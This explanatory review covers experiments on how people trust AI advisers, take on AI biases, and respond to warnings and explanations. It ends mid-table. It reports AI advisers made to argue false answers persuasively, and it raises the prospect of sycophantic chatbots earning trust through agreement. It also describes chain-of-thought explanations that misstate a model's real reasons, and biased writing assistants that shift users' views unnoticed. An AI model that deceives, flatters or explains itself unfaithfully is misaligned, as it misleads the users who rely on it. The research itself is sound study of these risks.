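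The adviser's record affected participants' opinions of it more than it affected their decisions. In Experiment 1, they rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Even without feedback, participants in Experiment 2 thought the helpful adviser had been wrong less often than the unhelpful one, but they followed both equally.

Participants who got feedback also thought it about equally likely that the unhelpful adviser had made mistakes and that someone had instructed it to mislead them. A user who mistakes deception for error may think that asking more careful questions will solve the problem.

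Jones and colleagues argue that such prompt, clear feedback is uncommon. It may take years to find out that financial or dietary advice was wrong, and a job application may fail for reasons unrelated to the advice behind it. Some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer. But daily life offers weaker feedback, such as a colleague's doubts or a check against a second website, which the experiments did not test.

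### Talking people out of a right answer

Experiment 3 was a harder test for the adviser. The last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so anyone who followed it gave up a correct belief. The researchers randomly assigned the 420 undergraduates to get feedback or not, so differences between the participants in the first two experiments can't explain the result.

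For each of the five questions, some participants saw only a one-line hint from an "LLM Assistant" naming the supposedly correct answer, and had no conversation. The table shows how many people adopted the wrong answer to the last question.

| | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
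| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

The result again depended on feedback. Without feedback, the unhelpful adviser persuaded slightly more people in conversation than the helpful one did, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Overall, conversations persuaded 42% of participants and hints persuaded 17%, so most people did not simply accept the AI's answer, but they were much more likely to change their minds when it could argue. A good track record did not reliably increase the success of conversations more than that of hints, at least on the main measure. People may therefore have learned whether the adviser's answers were a good clue, much as they would learn whether a thermometer is accurate, without developing a more personal kind of trust through conversation.

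### The same record in a person

In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human ones. Of the American adults they recruited online, 263 made decisions after talking to either GPT-5 or another participant. Everyone got feedback, and each adviser had either a helpful or a mixed record. The human advisers, like the AI, had to argue for the answer the researchers assigned.

Across all five conversations, the AI's success rate was 83%, compared with 65% for people. The next table covers only the last conversation, in which the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

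| Share who followed the adviser | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| After four right answers | 90% | 51% |
| After two right and two wrong | 55% | 45% |
| When arguing for the true answer | 78% | 65% |
| When arguing for the false answer | 63% | 33% |

An AI with a perfect record was far more persuasive than one with a mixed record. For human advisers, the difference was only six points and could be due to chance. This partly resembles algorithm aversion, because the AI lost more influence than human advisers did after making mistakes. But the AI had more influence to lose, and even after two wrong answers it persuaded about as many people as a human adviser who had been right every time.

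One possible explanation is that people expect a machine to behave consistently, so they treat its past performance as a better guide to its next answer. Another is that the human advisers explained themselves badly. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". Feedback might confirm that such an adviser was right, but the explanation would give people little reason to rely on that adviser again.

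The experiment is a poor substitute for comparing a chatbot with an expert, because its human advisers were ordinary participants who often knew little about the question and could not choose which side to take. A colleague who works with contracts every day, and says what she really thinks about them, might gain much more trust from a good record.

The researchers also didn't tell participants whether their adviser was a person or an AI. Of those who talked to the AI, 94% recognised it as one. Among those who talked to a person, 53% thought they were talking to an AI, and this belief had no detectable effect on whether they followed the advice. The AI's advantage therefore probably came more from what it wrote than from its reputation. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers'.

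False claims succeeded 63% of the time when the AI made them and 33% of the time when people did. True claims succeeded more often than false ones, by 15 points for the AI and 32 points for human advisers. Like the quiz with Claude, this suggests that the truth helps human advisers more than it helps AI, but the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

The human figure also depends on the artificial task. When human advisers had to argue against the answer they had originally chosen, they succeeded 74% of the time with true claims and 26% with false ones. When they argued for their original answer, the figures were 56% and 43%. People seem to be bad at defending something they think is false, but a colleague who sincerely believes his own mistake doesn't have that difficulty.

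### Whether trust starts high

Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in an AI adviser starts high and that bad experiences reduce it, while good ones add little. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, before the adviser had any record, 83% of participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer, compared with 50% for human advisers. In the last conversation, 90% of those who disagreed with the AI switched if its record was perfect, and 55% if its record was mixed. Experiment 2 suggests the same, since people without feedback followed every adviser about as often as people with feedback followed the best one.

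This lopsided pattern doesn't require any special attitude to machines. Suppose a user starts out trusting a chatbot as much as if she had already seen it answer ten questions and get nine right. After four more answers, *r* of them right, her estimate of its accuracy is:

estimated accuracy = (9 + *r*) / 14

Four right answers raise her estimate from 90% to 93%, while four wrong ones cut it to 64%. If she had started as a sceptic, with one right answer in ten, four right answers would raise her estimate from 10% to 36%, and four wrong ones would lower it only to 7%. A sensible person changes their mind more after a surprising result than after an expected one, so someone who begins with high expectations learns mostly from failures.

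But Experiment 3 suggests that people can gain trust too. With feedback, 67% followed the adviser that had always been right, compared with 38% without feedback. For the adviser that had always been wrong, feedback lowered the figure from 48% to 21%. Feedback therefore raised reliance on the good adviser about as much as it reduced reliance on the bad one. Participants were defending answers they felt sure of, so few would have followed the adviser without a good reason, which left room for a good record to increase reliance.

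Experiment 4 may also have hidden a gain from a good track record. The AI argued for the true answer about 80% of the time in the first conversations used as the starting point, but only half the time in the last conversation, which made its task harder there. When the researchers compared conversations with equal shares of true and false answers, a perfect record raised the AI's success from 74% to 90%. They had not planned this comparison, and the gain was less certain when they used a different starting point. The evidence for high initial trust is strong, at least for factual questions like these, but the evidence that good experiences add little to it is much weaker.

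### When people notice a false claim

People had some ability to tell right advice from wrong before the AI had a track record. Across all four experiments, if participants disagreed with the AI in their first conversation, it persuaded them 82% of the time when it was right and 60% when it was wrong. In Experiment 2, the figures were 88% and 54%. By the last conversation, the gap across all four experiments had shrunk to three points.

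The choice of questions seems to explain much of this change. Early conversations were about answers that participants felt sure of, while the last conversation in Experiments 1 and 2 was about one they were unsure of. Jones and colleagues estimated that the AI's truth advantage was about one point among participants who were 50% confident, but about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Most of the difference arose because participants with correct answers were much harder to mislead when they were more confident.

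Discussion seems to have helped participants tell true answers from false ones. In the first four rounds of Experiment 3, participants without feedback who saw only hints were no more likely to resist false answers than true ones. When those who could talk to the adviser disagreed with it, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. A knowledgeable person can check an argument for contradictions or steps that don't follow.

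Sometimes the AI itself revealed that the answer it was defending was wrong. In a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, the AI had to argue that the starter would reach half of its day-10 size on day 5. The correct answer is day 9, and the AI abandoned its position in 54% of the conversations. Across the experiments, the AI rarely abandoned its position, and when it did, it was nearly always defending a false answer. Excluding these cases made the average truth advantage too small to rule out chance, but strengthened the link with confidence.

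Knowing about a subject therefore gives people some protection, although they often ask chatbots about things they don't know. Confidence is also an imperfect guide to knowledge. Of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. That figure is unusually high because the researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong, but users might need advice on misleading questions like these.

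Willingness to think hard seems to have mattered more than expertise in the subject. In the first three experiments, participants who said they enjoyed demanding thinking were somewhat less likely to change their answer. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a field were no more resistant to false or true arguments in it.

Participants without feedback often rejected the unhelpful adviser's false claims in the first four conversations, yet they were just as ready to follow it in the last one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

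### Learning from agreement

In earlier work, people did learn, without feedback, how good an adviser was. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that participants gave less weight to advice than to their own opinions, but quickly formed views of different advisers. It also concluded that an adviser can lose a good reputation more easily than gain one, so this asymmetry is not unique to AI.

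According to Jones and colleagues, participants in that work guessed the years of historical events and saw an adviser's guess with a range of possible years. Someone who doesn't know the answer can still tell that an adviser has little idea if the range runs from 1100 to 2020, or if the guess for the US constitution is 1450. A guess of 1778 might remind her of something she half knows. A choice between "up" and "down" reveals much less about what the adviser knows, and a fluent chatbot can make an implausible answer sound reasonable.

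Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested another way of learning without feedback. In their first experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots, then heard from one of four virtual advisers, each with a face and a voice. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The more accurate advisers had more influence in both groups. The researchers found no reliable difference between the groups, but with 23 people in each, the experiment could have missed a modest one.

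People can learn in this way by noticing how often an adviser agrees with them. If a participant is right with probability *a*, an adviser is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, then:

P(agree) = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

A participant who is right 70% of the time will agree with the better advisers on 62% of questions and with the worse ones on 54%. She can learn more by taking her own confidence into account. If she is certain of her answer, an adviser who disagrees is probably wrong, but if she is guessing, she learns very little from the disagreement.

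The experiments with AI advisers removed this clue. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions in Experiments 1 and 2 so that each participant had been right on two and wrong on two. With *a* equal to 0.5, the formula gives 50% agreement whatever the adviser's accuracy. The helpful adviser agreed with a participant's two right answers, and the unhelpful one agreed with the two wrong answers. Participants couldn't use their confidence to tell the advisers apart either, because the researchers had picked right and wrong answers that participants were very sure of.

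Participants also had only four conversations in which to learn, whereas those in the dots experiment saw each adviser 100 times. The results without feedback therefore show only that people failed to learn an AI's quality over a few conversations in which their own answers were no better than chance. A user who asks about an unfamiliar area of law may be in a similar position, but a lawyer who asks the same questions is much more likely to notice that the chatbot is unreliable.

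Agreement is misleading when the adviser shares the user's mistakes. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung independently varied advisers' accuracy and how often they agreed with participants. Without feedback, participants rated the more agreeable advisers as more competent, while accuracy did not detectably affect the ratings. Accuracy did affect whose advice participants took, but less than agreement did. Even participants who got feedback gave extra credit to advisers who agreed with them.

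A third experiment used advisers who were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. One agreed more often when participants were sure of a correct answer, and another when they were unsure. Without feedback, participants rated the first adviser highest, although its lead over the second could be due to chance. With feedback, they preferred the second, who supported them when they were unsure and most needed help.

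A sycophantic chatbot could therefore build a good reputation without being accurate. So could one that has learned common misconceptions from human writing, because it would agree with its users most confidently when they are sure of something false.

### Sending money to the same partner

A repeated trust game tests how people learn from immediate feedback, because participants see what their partner returned after each round. *Humans Adjust Trust Based on Experience, AI Prefers Humans Regardless* describes a 50-round game in which researchers presented partners as either human or AI and made some more trustworthy than others. Participants came to invest more in trustworthy partners and less in untrustworthy ones, even when they met a different partner in every round.

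Hang, Ling and Liu report results from 100 people in what appears to be an expanded version of the same study. Participants reacted about as strongly to unexpected generosity as to unexpected betrayal, so trust does not seem to have been easier to lose than to gain in this game. The researchers also had ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 play as investors, and these models adapted little, if at all, to their partners' behaviour. All three models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

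Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, found that people learned differently from partners labelled human and partners labelled AI. The 148 participants played 20 rounds of an investment game with each of six partners. A program returned the money 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Participants invested equally in both kinds of partner at first, but over time they invested more in the AI ones, and a loss was less likely to make them stop investing in an AI partner.

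The researchers fitted a learning model to these choices. In models of this kind, a player keeps an estimate *V* of how likely the partner is to return the money, and updates it after each outcome:

new *V* = *V* + α × (outcome − *V*)

The outcome is 1 if the money comes back and 0 if it doesn't, and the learning rate, α, sets how far the player's estimate, *V*, moves towards that outcome. In an invented example where *V* is 0.6 and the partner keeps the money, an α of 0.3 lowers *V* to 0.42, while an α of 0.15 lowers it only to 0.51. Tan and colleagues found a lower learning rate for losses when the partner was an AI, but the rate for gains did not differ significantly.

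Reacting slowly to losses is sensible with a partner who returns the money 75% of the time, because a single loss is probably bad luck, but it is expensive with one who returns it 25% of the time. Lower return rates made participants withdraw faster from human partners, but had no detectable effect on how their investment in AI partners changed. Participants may therefore have been less able to tell good AI partners from bad ones, or less willing to act on the difference.

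This is almost the opposite of the algorithm aversion in Dietvorst's forecasting studies. People in those studies had expected more of the model than of themselves, so its errors surprised them, whereas participants in the trust game began with similar expectations of human and machine partners. People may also see a partner who keeps the money as selfish or disloyal if it is a human, but only as unpredictable if it is a machine, though the trust game did not test this explanation.

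High initial trust in AI advice doesn't seem to extend to dealings involving money. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people were less trusting and less cooperative in two-player economic games when ChatGPT took over their partner's decision. But in three experiments with 975 people, in which humans and chatbots competed to be chosen as partners, participants learned to prefer the trustworthy AI (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025, *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*). Someone may expect a chatbot to know physics without expecting it to share money fairly, and doing one well is weak evidence that it will do the other well.

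## How people take over an AI's bias

People who use an AI for long enough learn from it, and what they learn can include its systematic errors. An inherited bias is an error of this kind that a person keeps making without the AI. For example, if a chatbot repeatedly and wrongly told an office manager that contracts like hers require thirty days' notice, she might start to assume thirty days without asking it.

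Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether a bias can pass from people to a machine and then to other people, and whether it grows on the way. "Bias" here means a tendency to err in one direction, whether or not it concerns race or sex. Their experiments involved 1,401 people.

### From people to a machine and back

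In the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces in each set were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder and half were happier, so an unbiased person would say "sad" 50% of the time. Participants said it 53% of the time. Most of this bias came from the first block, when they said "sad" 57% of the time, and it largely disappeared afterwards.

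The researchers then trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on these 5,000 answers. When they tested it on 300 new arrays, again evenly balanced, it called 65% of them sad.

Next, 50 new people did the task. Working alone, they said "sad" 49.9% of the time. For the following 300 arrays, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer to the same array, and could then change their own. Their first answers were "sad" 56.3% of the time, rising from 51% in the first block to 61% in the last. They gave these answers before the network's answer appeared, so their own judgement had shifted and they weren't just copying it.

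In a second chain, people took the network's place. Fifty participants looked at 100 arrays alongside the original group's answers, then judged ten new arrays alone. They said "sad" 55% of the time, not reliably more than the original group's 53%. A final group of 50 saw these people's answers and hardly changed. They said "sad" 50.6% of the time before they saw anyone else's answers, and 51.5% of their first answers were "sad" once they had started seeing them.

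The human chain leaves out much of how people influence each other. Participants saw only strangers' answers and could not argue, repeat a rumour or choose whom to listen to. The final group also had less bias to pick up, since 55% of its advisers' answers were "sad", compared with 65% of the network's.

### Why the network was more biased than its teachers

The researchers had trained the network to predict what people would answer. When people's answers are inconsistent, even a small lean is useful for prediction. Suppose the answers were completely random, except that 53% of them were "sad". The faces would then provide no information, and the best strategy would be to predict "sad" every time, which would match 53% of the answers. Predicting "sad" for a random 53% of the arrays would match fewer:

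0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 50.2%

The best predictor therefore turns a lean of 3 percentage points into one of 50, the largest possible.

Real answers are less random than that, but the same thing happens with borderline cases. If people call a borderline array sad 53% of the time, a network that always outputs the most likely answer will label every array like it sad. The slight bias toward sad makes no difference on an obviously happy array. When people's answers are less consistent, more arrays are borderline and the bias grows more.

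Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the network on four sets of labels. In the table, bias is the number of percentage points by which "sad" exceeded 50%.

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct labels, with 3% switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
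| Random labels with a slight lean to "sad" | 50% | 3 | 50 |

With clean labels the bias stayed at 3 points, while with random labels the network classified every array as sad. Cleaner training data would therefore reduce amplification even if the original bias remained.

The amplification also depends on the network always giving the most likely answer. If it instead gave each answer as often as it estimated people would, the bias would stay at about 3 points. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so they may not amplify a bias as much as this network did.

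The network was right on 66% of the arrays, slightly more than the 63% managed by the people who had taught it. Someone who learned from it could therefore have become a little more accurate and more biased at the same time. Glickman and Sharot point out that learning from a machine can be rational for someone who thinks it is better at the task.

### The label and the answers

People may have learned more from the network because its answers were more biased, or because they thought more highly of an AI than of a person. To separate these explanations, the researchers mislabeled the answers shown to two more groups. One group saw the network's answers but believed they came from another participant. The other saw people's answers but believed they came from an AI.

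| Answers came from | Label | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "sad" first answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 |
| AI | Human | 17% | 3.9 |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 |
| People | Human | 11% | 0.9 |

People changed their answer about twice as often, or more, when the answer they disagreed with was labelled as an AI's rather than a person's. People in the source-label experiments similarly gave more weight to advice from an "algorithm". The bias people learned depended more on the answers themselves than on the label. The network's answers shifted people's own judgement even when they were labelled as a person's, probably because they were more biased and more consistent. The AI label added to the learned bias only gradually during the task.

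If this holds elsewhere, telling people to think less highly of AI would make them defer to it less often but would not stop them from absorbing a bias they see hundreds of times.

### An influence people did not notice

Glickman and Sharot used a different task to compare a biased program with an accurate one. They asked 120 people to watch 100 moving dots for a second and estimate what percentage were moving to the right. Each person worked with three simple programs, for 30 displays each. The accurate program always gave the correct percentage. The biased program gave answers that were 25 points too high on average, and the noisy program made errors of the same size in random directions. Participants decided how much weight to give a program's answer before they saw it, so they had to rely on its past answers.

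Participants overestimated by an average of 0.6 points when working alone and 2.7 points when working with the biased program. The noisy program did not give them a detectable bias. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased program for five blocks, and their overestimate averaged 5 points and grew over time. People therefore adopted a small part of the program's 25-point error.

The accurate program made people better at the task. Their average error fell from 15 points to 13.5, and in a follow-up that used only this program, it fell by 3.6 points. They learned from its answers in the same way as others learned from biased ones, so preventing people from learning from AI altogether would also prevent improvements like these.

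Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but by the researchers' measures the two had influenced them equally. This comparison is rough because it puts a fall in error and a rise in bias on the same scale. A more telling result is that participants thought the biased program had influenced them about as much as the noisy one, although only the biased program had pulled their estimates to one side. People who don't know their judgement has shifted have little reason to correct it.

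### Pictures, résumés and first impressions

People are unlikely to have strong opinions about moving dots, so Glickman and Sharot also tested a social judgement. They asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used program that makes images from text, for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. In the United States, men of all races hold only 44% of these jobs.

In an experiment with 100 people, participants repeatedly saw six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups (white, Asian and Black), and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at the AI-generated images, three at a time for a second and a half, and did the task again. The share of choices that were white men rose from 32% to 38%. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28% to 27%.

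The images contained no advice, so people can pick up a bias just by looking at a machine's output. But choosing among six strangers has no right answer, and the researchers had told participants that the images showed financial managers, which some may have taken as a hint about what the researchers wanted. The second test also came straight after the images.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés with advice from an AI that favoured some racial groups over others. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), people showed little bias without the advice, but their choices matched those of a severely biased AI about 90% of the time. They could see the AI's picks while choosing, so the result shows that they followed biased advice, but not that they would keep the bias once the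 advice was gone.

An AI can also work against a bias people already have. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) asked 782 people for their first impressions of young white men and women from photographs. On each trial, participants chose character traits from a list. An earlier study had rated how strongly people associate each trait with men or women. Working alone, participants tended to choose stereotypically male traits for men and female traits for women. They then judged new faces with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI.

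Recommendations that fitted the stereotypes made participants' choices more stereotyped. When the recommendations contradicted the stereotypes, the bias reversed, so that participants chose more "male" traits for women than for men. Allan and colleagues measured how much of the recommendations' bias people took up:

share taken up = gap between the traits chosen for men and women / gap between the traits recommended for them

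In the second experiment, the share was 46% for stereotyped recommendations and 29% for those that challenged stereotypes. Allan and colleagues concluded that reinforcing advice spreads more easily, but their measure favors such advice because participants already leaned that way. Suppose the recommended gap is 100 units, participants start with a gap of 10, and either kind of advice moves them by 40. Reinforcing advice takes them to 50 and challenging advice takes them to −30, which gives shares of 50% and 30% of the recommended gap, even though both moved participants equally. The difference in the experiment could therefore come largely from where participants started.

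Participants accepted stereotypically male traits for women's faces as readily as stereotypically female ones, but they were less willing to accept stereotypically female traits for men's faces.

In the last two experiments, short descriptions written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model released in 2022, replaced the highlighted traits. Stereotype-challenging advice became more persuasive in this form, and the shares for the two kinds of advice no longer differed reliably. Neutral descriptions removed participants' bias completely when the model mostly used the researchers' trait words, but did not remove it when the model could rephrase them freely. Participants saw the advice while they chose, and the researchers did not test whether any change in their bias lasted.

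### After the AI is switched off

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) studied what people did after an AI that had been helping them was taken away. Participants diagnosed a made-up disease from images of tissue with dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and for the others it was positive if most were light. A supposed AI labelled each sample as positive or negative. It was right about 50 of the 60 samples and wrong about all ten in which 40% of the cells were dark.

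People could see that these ten labels were wrong if they looked carefully. In an experiment with 199 people, those who worked without the AI misclassified 6% of the mislabeled samples, while those who saw its labels misclassified 35%. When everyone then worked without the AI, the error rate among people who had used it earlier fell to 18%, still well above the 5% rate among people who had never used it.

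The bias also spread to new cases. The second phase included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the rule could not classify. People who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 of the five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.2 for people who had not.

In another experiment, 197 people did the task both with and without the AI, in different orders.

| Order | Errors with the AI | Errors alone |
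|---|---|---|
| AI first, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Alone first, then AI | 37% | 7% |

Practicing without the AI first did not protect people from its errors once its labels appeared. People who started with the AI made almost as many errors when they later worked without it. Noticing the AI's mistakes didn't protect everyone either, since 81% of participants in this experiment said they had detected errors in its recommendations.

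Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have needed time to start looking carefully again after relying on the labels, or they may have learned a new rule from them. The errors on evenly mixed samples favour the second explanation, because careful looking would not have settled those cases. Learning a new rule would have been reasonable, since the disease was fictional, the AI was usually right, and participants got feedback only during practice. Some may have decided that the labels reflected something about borderline samples that the instructions had left out. A doctor with years of training, or one who sees what happens to her patients, would have more reason to trust her own judgement.

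### Whether warnings help

The simplest remedy would be to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested this with the same task. In the first of three experiments, some of the 175 students were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and the rest nothing about its accuracy. In the other two, some participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives error rates on the samples that the AI always got wrong.

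| Experiment and group | With the AI | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

People who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those who read "80% correct", which means the same thing, but the difference could be due to chance. The "20% wrong" group did reliably better than the uninformed group only in the second half of the phase with the AI.

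The uninformed group made the most errors, even though its members estimated the AI's error rate at 22% on average, closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate. A lack of information about the AI's accuracy therefore doesn't seem to have been their main problem. Perhaps the words "20% wrong" prompted people to check.

The third experiment is the least encouraging about warnings. While the AI was on, warned people made eight times as many errors as people without it, and barely fewer than unwarned people. Once the AI was off, the warned group no longer differed reliably from people who had never used it, whereas the unwarned group did. Vicente and Matute take this difference as evidence that the warning reduced inherited bias, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably from each other, so this experiment alone doesn't establish that. The results favored warnings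 in all three experiments, which makes some benefit likely. In the first two, however, warnings did not detectably reduce people's tendency to extend the bias to evenly mixed samples.

Warnings could also make people reject good advice. Vicente and Matute saw no sign of this, but their participants could easily classify the other samples without help, so the experiments were a weak test of it. They cite work by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was fair.

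Warnings seem to do even less when the AI influences opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set to favour one side. It changed both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which an AI assistant suggested biased ways to complete sentences to 2,582 people in all. The participants' attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most noticed neither the bias nor its influence. Warning them before or after they used the assistant made no difference.

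One reason for the difference may be that warned participants can check the AI by counting the cells in a tissue sample, while warned writers have no similar way to check an opinion about society. The writing assistant also influenced people more than the same suggestions shown as static text, which suggests that people partly persuaded themselves by putting the AI's views into their own writing.

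A warning may work better if it comes with each decision and is specific to that case. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tests this idea on parole decisions. Participants judged cases alone, with an AI, and with an AI plus a visual explanation of its possible ethnic bias. The explanation made the joint decisions fairer.

### How long the bias lasts and whether it spreads

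In these experiments, people usually worked with the AI for minutes, and the researchers tested them straight afterwards. Vicente and Matute's later online tasks took about 14 minutes, including the part without the AI. Glickman and Sharot say more research is needed on whether the bias lasts. The persuasion experiments give some reason to expect it to fade, since most of the AI's effect on policy opinions had disappeared within months. But those participants had a single conversation, whereas a radiologist or recruiter might use the same system every day for years.

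Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues that provides a little evidence from a real workplace. Clinicians who repeatedly saw a model's predictions unintentionally changed their own decisions, and Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria. A case study can't rule out other causes, and a change towards an accurate model's criteria would be an improvement.

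Glickman and Sharot stopped after one round, so it is also unclear how far a bias would grow if the loop continued. The last group's answers were more biased than the original ones, so a second network trained on them would probably have been even more biased. But people who did the face task alone tended to lose their initial bias with practice, which could weaken the bias between rounds.

An AI's bias can spread beyond its users only if they pass it on to other people. The human-only chain suggests that slight biases don't spread well between people, because each person learns very little from the previous person's scattered answers. Useful discoveries can spread much further. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025), successive generations of players learned from earlier ones, and some players in the first generation were machines.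 The machines found a better strategy that people tended to miss because they favoured short-sighted solutions. Later players preferred to learn from the machines, and every human player in the last generation could trace their line of teachers back to a machine.

That strategy spread because it produced better results. A biased rule for reading tissue samples would produce worse results, and people who could see them would have a reason to abandon the rule. Employers rarely find out how the applicants they rejected would have performed, so a biased hiring rule could last much longer.

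## Whether explanations and stated confidence improve reliance

People who can't judge an AI by its results, because they never learn how a decision turned out, may still be able to judge it by its reasons. If a chatbot tells the office manager that her notice period is thirty days "because most service contracts use thirty days", she can see that the answer doesn't come from her own contract. She could then reject it and go on accepting answers with better support. In the terms of the Ada and Ben example, a good explanation would lower *W*, the share of wrong advice she follows, without lowering *R*, the share of right advice she follows. An honest statement of confidence might do the same with less reading.

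### Reasons for right and wrong answers

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested explanations on tasks at which people and AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who had AI help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a test question. Each condition had about 100 participants, who learned after every question whether they had been right. They could not earn the top bonuses for reviews by copying the AI, because it was right 84% of the time and those bonuses required accuracy above 90%.

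On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time working alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. At least on beer reviews and law school questions, they tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong.

These two effects can cancel out. If a share *p* of the AI's answers to yes-or-no questions is right, then:

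change in final accuracy = *p* × (rise in *R*) − (1 − *p*) × (rise in *W*)

With an AI that is right 84% of the time, a 2-point rise in *R* cancels out a 10.5-point rise in *W*. The final scores alone would show no effect, even though people had become much easier to mislead.

An explanation of a single answer is a one-sided argument. For the law school questions, one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, so even the AI's wrong answers came with one. Bansal and colleagues also showed people the evidence for the two most likely answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

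Explanations can also make people trust an AI less. Irlenbusch describes an experiment on classifying film reviews in which highlighted keywords or confidence scores reduced trust when the AI's logic looked unintuitive. An AI with a strange method may still be accurate, so some people who lose trust in it could rely on it too little.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether checking an AI is worth the effort. In a simple version of this idea, where a check always reveals a mistake, a user should check when:

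(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

Here *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer and *c* is the cost of checking. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time and a missed deadline costs $2,000, checking is worth up to $100 of the manager's time. Reading a long contract may take more than $100 of that time. If the chatbot gives a page number and quotes the right clause, the manager can check the answer in a minute, but a remark about what most contracts say saves no time.

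The researchers tested the idea in five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance only on the harder mazes, not the easy ones, and the reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. People also followed wrong advice less often when correct answers paid more.

This could explain why Bansal's participants gained so little. They needed only about 17 seconds to classify a review, so highlighted words could save them little work. But explanations are unusually likely to help with mazes, because anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it reaches the exit. The reasons for a medical or moral judgement are rarely that easy to check.

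### Errors in a language model's reasoning

Language models can write out their reasoning step by step, in what researchers call a chain of thought, but this text may not show how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent-looking argument each time. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, describes similar cases in which reordering the options in a multiple-choice question changed a model's answer, but the model's explanation gave a different reason.

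A user can still use an explanation like this to check an answer, since a valid proof is valid however the model found it. But the explanation is little help in predicting the model's next answer. A model that is biased towards answering "yes" will probably stay biased, and users may never detect this from the individual arguments it gives.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice when an AI's reasoning is faulty. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated how much they agreed with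 the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 16% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
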